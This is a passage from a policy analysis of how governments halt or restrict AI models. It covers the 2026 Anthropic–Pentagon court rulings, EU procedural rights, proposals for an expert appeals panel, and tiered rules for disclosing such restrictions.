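Two courts reached opposite results in 2026 on a different dispute between Anthropic and the government. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon responded by designating the company a supply chain risk and excluding it from defence work. The cases concern military purchasing, and Claude stayed on sale to the public throughout. They are useful mainly as evidence of how far judges will trust officials' claims about national security and AI.

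The Pentagon relied on two statutes to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. The newer statute, from 2018, lets a company petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of being notified (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic challenged the designation made under the older statute, along with the orders to agencies and contractors, before Judge Lin in California.

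Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech and denied it due process. The Pentagon's whole case rested on a four-page memo, written one business day after Hegseth ordered the designation. The memo said that Anthropic might disable or alter its model during a military operation. But the company couldn't reach its models once they were running on the military's systems, and the government stopped defending the claim. Lin thought that Anthropic could easily have cleared up the misunderstanding if officials had asked first. The chance to seek reconsideration later didn't make up for their failure to ask, because the government had shown no urgency.

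She also objected that Emil Michael, the official negotiating the disputed contract with Anthropic, had written the assessment, when the rules required the Pentagon's intelligence under secretary to write it. The statute also required Hegseth to consider less intrusive measures, but he had merely stated that there weren't any.

The D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Pentagon on 25 September. The majority found "ample support" for the conclusion that keeping Claude in the department's systems was a national security risk covered by the 2018 statute, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* summarises the majority's reasoning that Hegseth was responsible for balancing the risks of new technology and hadn't exceeded his authority. Judge Karen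 LeCraft Henderson dissented. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November.

The different statutes explain part of the conflict, but the judges also differed in how closely they examined the Pentagon's reasons. Supreme Court precedent allows both approaches. Just Security contrasts Trump v. Hawaii (2018), in which the Court deferred to the president on a travel ban, with Department of Commerce v. New York (2019), in which it rejected the official reason for a census question because it seemed contrived. A judge reviewing an order to halt a model for security reasons could follow either precedent.

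Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump, criticizes Lin's ruling in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). He agrees with her that invoking national security can't end judicial review, but argues that she gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its technology.

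Neither decision is a close precedent for an order to halt a model. The government has unusually wide freedom to choose its own suppliers, so judges may defer less to an order that stops sales to everyone than the September ruling suggests. But Anthropic was able to challenge the Pentagon's reasoning under the Administrative Procedure Act in California, which it couldn't do against an export order. Lin also had public statements by the president and Hegseth as evidence of retaliation, and a careful official who wanted to punish a developer wouldn't make such statements. In a future halt case, a developer would probably do best to show that officials misunderstood a checkable technical fact and never asked about it.

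### The right to be heard in the European Union

Article 94 of the EU AI Act gives providers of general-purpose models the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation. Officials must give a company at least ten working days to respond before they act against its product. When they do act, they must notify the company without delay, state the exact grounds, and explain how and by when it can challenge the decision.

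Officials can skip the hearing if the matter is too urgent, but they must hear the company as soon as possible afterwards and promptly review what they did. In an emergency like the one US officials described in June, the European Commission could therefore also act within hours. It would then have to review its action without waiting for the company to sue.

The provider has two months to ask the EU's General Court to annul the Commission's decision. The court would probably agree to review a "request" under Article 93, though the Commission might object that it isn't a decision. Since IBM v. Commission (1981), the EU courts have looked at whether a measure has binding legal effects, whatever its name, and a provider can be fined for ignoring an Article 93 request. The court could annul the request if the Commission lacked the power to make it, broke an essential procedural rule, misapplied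 the Act or misused its powers. If the Commission imposes a fine, the court can also cancel, reduce or increase it.

A final judgment often takes more than a year. The request stays in force until then unless the court's president suspends it, which requires the company to show a plausible case and a risk of serious and irreparable harm. Lost revenue doesn't usually count as irreparable, because the EU could compensate the company later.

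European customers would find it even harder to sue than Legion did. Someone who challenges a decision addressed to another company must show that it affects them in a way that sets them apart from everyone else. A Berlin software firm that had built its product on a withdrawn model would be in the same position as thousands of other customers, so the court would probably reject its case without considering whether the withdrawal was lawful.

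### A fast panel with security clearances

Courts are slow, and the officials who issued an order may not want to reverse it, so a standing panel of technical experts could hear appeals. Its members would already have security clearances and access to computing power. When a developer appealed, three of them might have 72 hours to examine the evidence, repeat the important tests and publish a short conclusion with any secret details removed.

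In June, such a panel could have tried the same bypass on harder targets with Fable 5 and with other companies' models. This would have answered a question that Anthropic's own comparison left open, without either side having to trust the other's tests.

Finding members for the panel would be difficult because many of the people who understand frontier models work for a developer, own shares in one or hope to join one. National laboratories and universities could supply some, and the panel could exclude anyone with a recent financial tie to the developer or its main competitors. If the government appointed every member and could dismiss them at will, developers would have little reason to trust the panel. Fixed terms and allowing each side to object to one member would help.

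The panel shouldn't have the final say on everything. Experts can estimate how much a model helps an attacker, but whether the country should accept that risk is a political question. An official could keep the power to overrule the panel but have to sign a written explanation for doing so. This would leave responsibility with someone who answers to the president and Congress, and make it embarrassing to ignore a clear technical finding.

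### Secret evidence in court

A judge can already read classified evidence privately. American courts have done this in cases about terrorist designations, where the designated organisation received only the unclassified material. This leaves the government's account largely untested, and a judge without technical training may not notice a mistake like the one in the Pentagon's memo.

Britain uses special advocates, lawyers with security clearances who see the secret evidence and argue against the government in a closed hearing. After seeing the evidence, they normally can't discuss the case with the person they represent without permission. This would be a serious handicap in an AI case, because the people most likely to spot a technical mistake are the developer's own engineers. Large developers sell to intelligence agencies, so they have some employees with clearances. A court procedure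 for halts could admit one or two of those employees to the hearing and require the government to give the company an unclassified summary detailed enough to answer.

Congress could assign appeals against orders to delay or pause a model to a small group of judges, available at short notice, who would have seven days to decide whether the order was lawful. The judges could rely on the panel's findings about the model and concentrate on whether officials had the power to act and followed the procedure. Smaller developers without cleared staff would need special advocates. Unless a closed court published edited versions of its decisions, other developers might not learn what its precedents allow officials to do.

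### Whether the restriction stays in force

The argument for keeping a restriction in force during an appeal is that wrongly keeping a model offline for a week deprives customers of a week's use, whereas wrongly restoring it may let attackers do damage that nobody can undo. Developers would also appeal against every order if doing so automatically suspended it. US drug and aviation regulators leave their restrictions in place during appeals, as do the US export rules and the EU courts.

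The argument for suspending the restriction during an appeal is that a short halt would otherwise end before the developer could win, making the appeal worthless. Officials also have little reason to hurry. By contrast, drug trials and aircraft groundings often last for months, so a sponsor or an airline can still benefit from winning an appeal after several weeks.

Temporary court rulings haven't been fast enough to solve this. Lin blocked the Pentagon's measures on 26 March, 17 days after Anthropic sued, then delayed her order by seven days so the government could appeal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* (2026). A developer that sued on the day of the June order and got relief at the same speed would have waited 24 days, six more than the controls lasted. The D.C. Circuit took four weeks to refuse Anthropic's emergency request.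 It saw only a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" and weighed that against interfering with the military during a conflict. Although the court sped up the case, it issued its final ruling 200 days after Anthropic's petition.

Suppose a panel estimates that lifting a justified restriction for a week would cause $100 million in expected damage, and that keeping an unjustified one would cost $35 million. The panel would then do better to keep the restriction if the chance that it is justified exceeds 35/135, or about 26%. Officials could usually meet that standard on the first day, but might not once independent experts had repeated the tests and found nothing unusual.

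This favours keeping the restriction in force at first, but only until the panel's deadline. If the panel found for the developer, or officials failed to give the panel the evidence in time, the restriction would end unless a senior official overruled the panel in writing or a judge extended the restriction. But a restriction on publishing model weights should last until the court has decided, because publication can't be undone.

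The panel could allow partial access to a model during its review. For instance, it could restore the model to hospitals and security teams within a day but keep it unavailable to anonymous accounts until the tests were finished.

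## What should be disclosed, to whom and when

Officials or developers could disclose five things about a halt request: that it exists, its legal basis, the reasons for it, the technical evidence and the outcome. A developer needs to know the reasons to appeal effectively, and customers can't challenge an order they don't know about. The risks of disclosing them differ greatly. An attacker gains little from learning that a government order took a model offline, but could gain a lot from reading the prompt that got past its safeguards.

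| What to disclose | Who needs it most | Harm from disclosing it too early |
|---|---|---|
| Existence of the request | Customers, who may need a substitute, and the public | Could reveal an unannounced product or hint at a dangerous ability |
| Legal basis | The developer, which must know whether it may refuse, and legislators | Almost none |
| Reasons | The developer, and rivals whose models may have the same problem | Could expose an intelligence source or a weakness |
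| Technical evidence | The developer and independent testers, then rivals | Could give attackers a method |
| Outcome | Customers, rivals, legislators and the public | Little, once a fix is in place |

The developer needs all five items before anyone else, because it has to decide what to fix and whether to appeal. The public can usually wait for the technical evidence. The legal basis is the easiest to publish, since the name of a statute doesn't help an attacker. If officials aren't relying on any statute, disclosing that tells the developer it is free to refuse.

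### The unpublished review framework

The June executive order classified the cyber benchmarks and the threshold for covered models, but not the framework for reviewing models before release. When the White House finished the framework in August, an official told Axios that just because it was unclassified didn't mean officials were going to "broadcast" it to everyone. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details.

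The White House won't publicly release its framework for evaluating AI models, which is odd for a voluntary scheme. Semafor reported industry concerns that companies left out of the briefing might not join because they knew too little about the framework, even though officials were planning a public event to promote it. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objecting to "secret, voluntary rules".

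Companies outside the process are also at a disadvantage to those inside it. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026), critics warn that the government may be quietly deciding who gets a head start. In a letter published by ARI (2026), 28 organisations argue that sharing the framework only with the largest companies hurts smaller and open-source labs. The signatories range from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right. They accept that officials may withhold some passages for security or confidentiality, but want officials to publish the framework's standards, requirements and structure.

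On 3 August, Senator Schiff and four other Democratic senators sent the administration nine questions and requested an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). In one question, they asked what legal authority officials have to informally request changes to a model while raising the possibility of export controls, and how officials record such requests. Without a written record, nobody can later establish what officials asked for.

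The senators also argued that unpredictable restrictions push customers towards Chinese models, noting that one Chinese lab's share price roughly doubled after the June order. This is weak evidence, because many things move share prices, but a business that can't find out when the government may cut off its supplier has a reason to arrange an alternative.

On 10 September CBS News reported that the framework was still unpublished. In October two Democratic senators wrote to administration officials to ask about the industry's influence on it, according to *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026).

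### The lawsuit over the framework

Protect Democracy, a non-profit, tried to get the framework's text through the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. It sued on 1 September, seeking the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026). The first release ran to 132 pages. Officials had blacked out almost everything except the names of two people involved, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026).

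On 30 October the government refused to release another 30 records, 60 pages in all. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that it did so despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the index of withheld records, which gives the administration's fullest reasons for secrecy:

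- The framework itself is seven pages long. Officials withheld it on grounds of national security, a 2015 law on sharing cyber information, and the protection of internal and presidential deliberations.
- A draft executive order from May covers the legal authority. Officials withheld it as deliberation and legal advice.
- Another 28 records, nearly all emails to AI labs, identify the trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model. Officials withheld them partly because the names came from the labs' confidential customer lists.

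The national security exemption applies only to properly classified information, so using it here is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. Officials may have classified the text since then, or parts of it may reveal the secret threshold. The claim about deliberations looks weaker, because the White House had declared the framework complete and gone through it with companies. No court appears to have ruled on these questions.

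The argument for keeping customer lists confidential has some merit, because competitors would like to see the names and attackers could target organisations with early access. But officials could publish the number and types of partners, and the criteria for choosing them, without naming any. De Mooy considers the approved list potentially the most consequential part of the process, and nobody outside the process knows how an organisation qualifies.

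The index is also relevant to whether developers need permission. The earliest of these emails dates from 25 June, the day before OpenAI opened its limited preview of GPT-5.6. If officials were clearing customers by email, the White House's later statement that it does not grant permission is harder to believe.

### The testing centre stops publishing

Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report of 9 June that officials had told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to pause public reports on its model reviews while the administration carried out the executive order. Three days after the Journal's report, the Commerce Department issued its order against Anthropic. The public has only Anthropic's account of what the centre's researchers thought of its safeguards, without the neutral comparison of Fable 5 with other models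 that the centre could have published.

Republican senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let the centre keep publishing "to the extent possible". In his letter, he pointed out that the centre's public reports had warned American businesses about security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). The centre had published one as recently as 1 May.

The centre has a reasonable case for withholding parts of such reports, since a detailed ranking of models by hacking ability would also help attackers choose one. It could leave out the prompts and the results of the hardest tests and still publish its overall conclusions. A pause in publishing while officials set up a new process is easier to defend for a few weeks than for several months, and the centre was still not publishing in November.

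### What OpenAI and Anthropic chose to publish

OpenAI disclosed on 26 June that it was limiting GPT-5.6 at the government's request and had shared the participants' names with officials. It did not name the offices that had asked, cite a legal basis, explain their concern or identify the customers. A day earlier, Axios had reported the request, based on a leak, and named the two White House offices that made it.

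On 12 June, within hours of receiving the US government's order, Anthropic disclosed the type of order, when it arrived, who had lost access and what it believed the government was worried about. It also explained why it disagreed. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

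Anthropic had to explain an outage to its customers and thought the order was a mistake, while OpenAI was still negotiating a broader release and had good reason not to embarrass officials. If disclosure is optional, developers will probably publish more when they are fighting the government than when they are cooperating with it. The public would then hear least about informal requests, which also leave the fewest official records.

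OpenAI could have kept the request secret. It had its own reasons for a phased release, and outsiders would have found it plausible that a preview for about 20 customers was routine. Anthropic couldn't have hidden that Fable 5 was gone, but it could have blamed a technical fault or called the shutdown its own precaution. Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued the government 11 days later, might then have complained only to Anthropic.

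The government may have issued similar orders earlier without the public learning of them. In PBS News' *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*, the Wall Street Journal's Amrith Ramkumar called the White House order the first of its kind "that we know about".

### Transparency reports

Technology companies already publish regular reports on government demands. Google began publishing counts of requests for user data and content removal in 2010, and OpenAI and Anthropic publish counts of requests for user data. These companies could add requests to delay or pause a model to the same reports. Google's content removal figures are the closest precedent because they also involve governments asking a company to take something down.

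US law limits what these reports can include about national security. Since 2015, companies that publish the number of secret demands they receive have had to use broad bands. One option is an annual total in bands of 100, so a company that received three demands would report "0 to 99". Twitter wanted to publish exact numbers but lost in a federal appeals court in 2023.

Reporting government demands in ranges can be informative when a company receives hundreds a year. But a lab might receive only two requests to halt a model, and readers would learn nothing useful from a range of "0 to 99". An exact figure would be more useful, but readers could probably work out which models it referred to. Annual totals are therefore a poor substitute for announcing each restriction, though they can reveal patterns across the industry.

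### National security letters

The FBI can use a national security letter to demand certain customer records from a phone or internet company without a judge's approval. It can also forbid the company to disclose the letter if a senior official certifies that disclosure could endanger national security, an investigation, diplomatic relations or someone's safety.

Courts have accepted this secrecy on conditions. In Doe v. Mukasey (2008), a federal appeals court in New York held that if the recipient objects to a ban on disclosure, the government must go to court to justify it, rather than leave the recipient to sue. Congress wrote a similar procedure into law in 2015, and another appeals court upheld the revised system in 2017. The FBI must also reconsider a ban when the investigation closes or three years after it opens.

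Those reviews matter because secrecy tends to last longer than it needs to. Nicholas Merrill, who ran a small internet company in New York, received a letter in 2004 and could not describe it fully until 2015.

If officials informally ask a lab to keep quiet, the lab gets no such review, but it also has no legal duty to obey. If Congress lets officials forbid a lab to disclose a halt, Congress should also require the government to justify the ban in court and reconsider it regularly. Three years between reviews would be far too long, since the whole Fable 5 episode lasted 19 days.

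### Public thresholds and secret tests

US export rules for encryption already combine a public threshold with secret methods. The rules generally apply special controls to products with symmetric keys longer than 56 bits.

De Mooy proposes a similar system for AI, with a public screen based on computing power or capability, followed by classified tests. The draft Great American AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁶ operations used in training, while the EU AI Act uses 10²⁵, a tenth of that. Computing power is a convenient measure because a developer knows before training starts how much it will use. But De Mooy warns that it is only a rough guide to danger, because a developer can stay just below the threshold or add abilities later with little extra computing power.

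Describing the capability would be more useful for cyber risks. Officials could announce that they review any model able to find and exploit unknown software flaws without human help. The announcement would reveal little to attackers, since Anthropic said in April that its Mythos model could do this, but it would have warned OpenAI what to expect.

### What investors must be told

A halt can also reduce a company's revenue, and securities law gives investors a claim to know about it if a reasonable investor would consider the information important. If a company has annual revenue of $50 billion and one model brings in a fifth of that, losing the model for 19 days would cost about $520 million, roughly 1% of annual revenue or 4% of a quarter's. That share is small, but investors might still care if the halt suggested that officials could stop the company's next model too.

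US rules don't require a listed company to announce every government order immediately, so a short halt could begin and end unannounced between two quarterly reports. But the company must not mislead investors, for example by praising demand for a model while hiding that officials have suspended it.

Companies must also be careful not to describe a risk as hypothetical after it has happened. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors sue Google's parent company, Alphabet, over filings that didn't mention a privacy flaw it had already discovered. The same principle matters for Anthropic, which filed for a public share offering in 2026. A prospectus that described a shutdown by the government only as a future possibility would be misleading after June.

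Securities law makes exceptions for secrecy. Companies must leave classified information out of their filings. A 2023 Securities and Exchange Commission rule normally gives a company four business days to report a cyber incident after deciding that it is important to investors, but the attorney general can delay the report, initially for up to 30 days, if disclosure would seriously endanger national security or public safety. This is a useful model because a named official must make the decision and the delay expires.

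Investors' rights can't replace a general duty to disclose halts. They don't cover a halt too small to affect the share price, and private companies have far fewer reporting duties.

### A tiered duty to disclose

A workable rule would release each kind of information when its benefits outweigh the danger. The time limits below are illustrative.

| Disclosure | Deadline | Audience | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
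| Notice | 24 hours after the restriction begins | Everyone | The model, who asked, whether it was a request or an order, the legal basis if any, and which users are affected |
| Confidential report | 3 days | Committees of Congress | The full reasons, the evidence and the names of approved customers |
| Reasons | 7 days | Everyone | The type of danger and the conditions for release, with narrow redactions |
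| Annual totals | Once a year | Everyone | The number of requests, their length and outcome, and how often officials delayed a notice |
| Review | 60 days after the restriction ends | Everyone | The evidence that is now safe to publish, what changed and any mistakes |

Both the government and the developer should publish the notice. The FDA mostly leaves drug companies to announce clinical holds, but an AI lab that depends on officials' goodwill may prefer to say nothing. Officials who restrict a model could publish the notice themselves, as the FAA does with its directives. A separate promise by the developer to publish would still help if officials failed to do so.

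A narrow redaction removes only the words that would cause harm and gives the reason for removing them. For example, officials might black out an intelligence source's name but leave the sentence describing the danger. Withholding all seven pages of the August framework is the opposite of a narrow redaction.

Confidential reports let legislators compare the public explanation with the real one. But members of Congress can't discuss classified material openly, and few have technical staff with clearances. The reports should therefore go to senior members of both parties, who could at least ask why two similar models received different treatment.

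De Mooy wants consequences for officials who don't report. She suggests a duty to notify an inspector general or Congress, a public log of waivers and extensions, and eventually an end to the review programme unless Congress renews it. She generally thinks classification should protect technical findings, not the existence, length or outcome of a review.

The main objection is that if every conversation became public, officials would stop making informal requests and issue formal orders instead. To reduce this risk, the disclosure duty should apply only once a developer delays, limits or withdraws a model in response to a request. Officials could still ask questions or request a test in private. Requests that a developer refuses would appear in the confidential report and the annual totals, so legislators could look for retaliation.

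Unannounced models need an exception too. A notice could reveal a developer's plans to competitors, or show spies which company has a model worth stealing. The developer could leave the model's name out of the notice until it announces the model, but should then disclose the earlier delay.

### When the notice would reveal an unpatched flaw

Suppose testers find a prompt that makes a publicly available model write working attack code for an unknown flaw in hospital software. The software's maker needs three weeks to prepare a patch, and officials order the model's developer to suspend it.

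Users would notice the suspension within minutes, so keeping the order secret would achieve little. The notice could refer to a security concern and cite the legal basis without mentioning hospitals. Attackers would learn that there was something to find and might try other models, but they wouldn't know which of thousands of products to examine. On day seven, officials could add that the model helped users attack unpatched software, and give a date for a fuller explanation. They should tell rival developers privately much sooner, so those companies can test their own models.

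The case is harder if the public wouldn't otherwise notice the restriction. Officials might ask a developer to postpone a model it hasn't announced, or to block questions about one piece of software. A notice could then give attackers their first clue. A named senior official should be able to delay the notice for 14 days and renew the delay once, enough to cover the three weeks needed for the patch. Congress would still receive its report on day three.

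The government must also have told the software's maker about the flaw. Otherwise, officials could delay a notice until a patch was ready without telling anyone who could write one, and the delay might never end. US agencies sometimes keep flaws secret to use them for spying, and they have a formal process for deciding which ones to keep. The NSA takes part in that process and also decides which AI models count as covered. The Secure AI Development Act, a proposal from the Office of Senator Warner (2026), would update how the government identifies and discloses AI-related vulnerabilities, and could include this condition.

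The technical evidence should stay secret for longer than the notice. Attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find what a patch fixed, and hospitals may take weeks to install the patch. Google's Project Zero usually publishes the details 30 days after a timely patch. But if attackers are already using the flaw, officials should warn hospitals immediately, even before a patch exists, because secrecy then mostly keeps hospitals from defending themselves.
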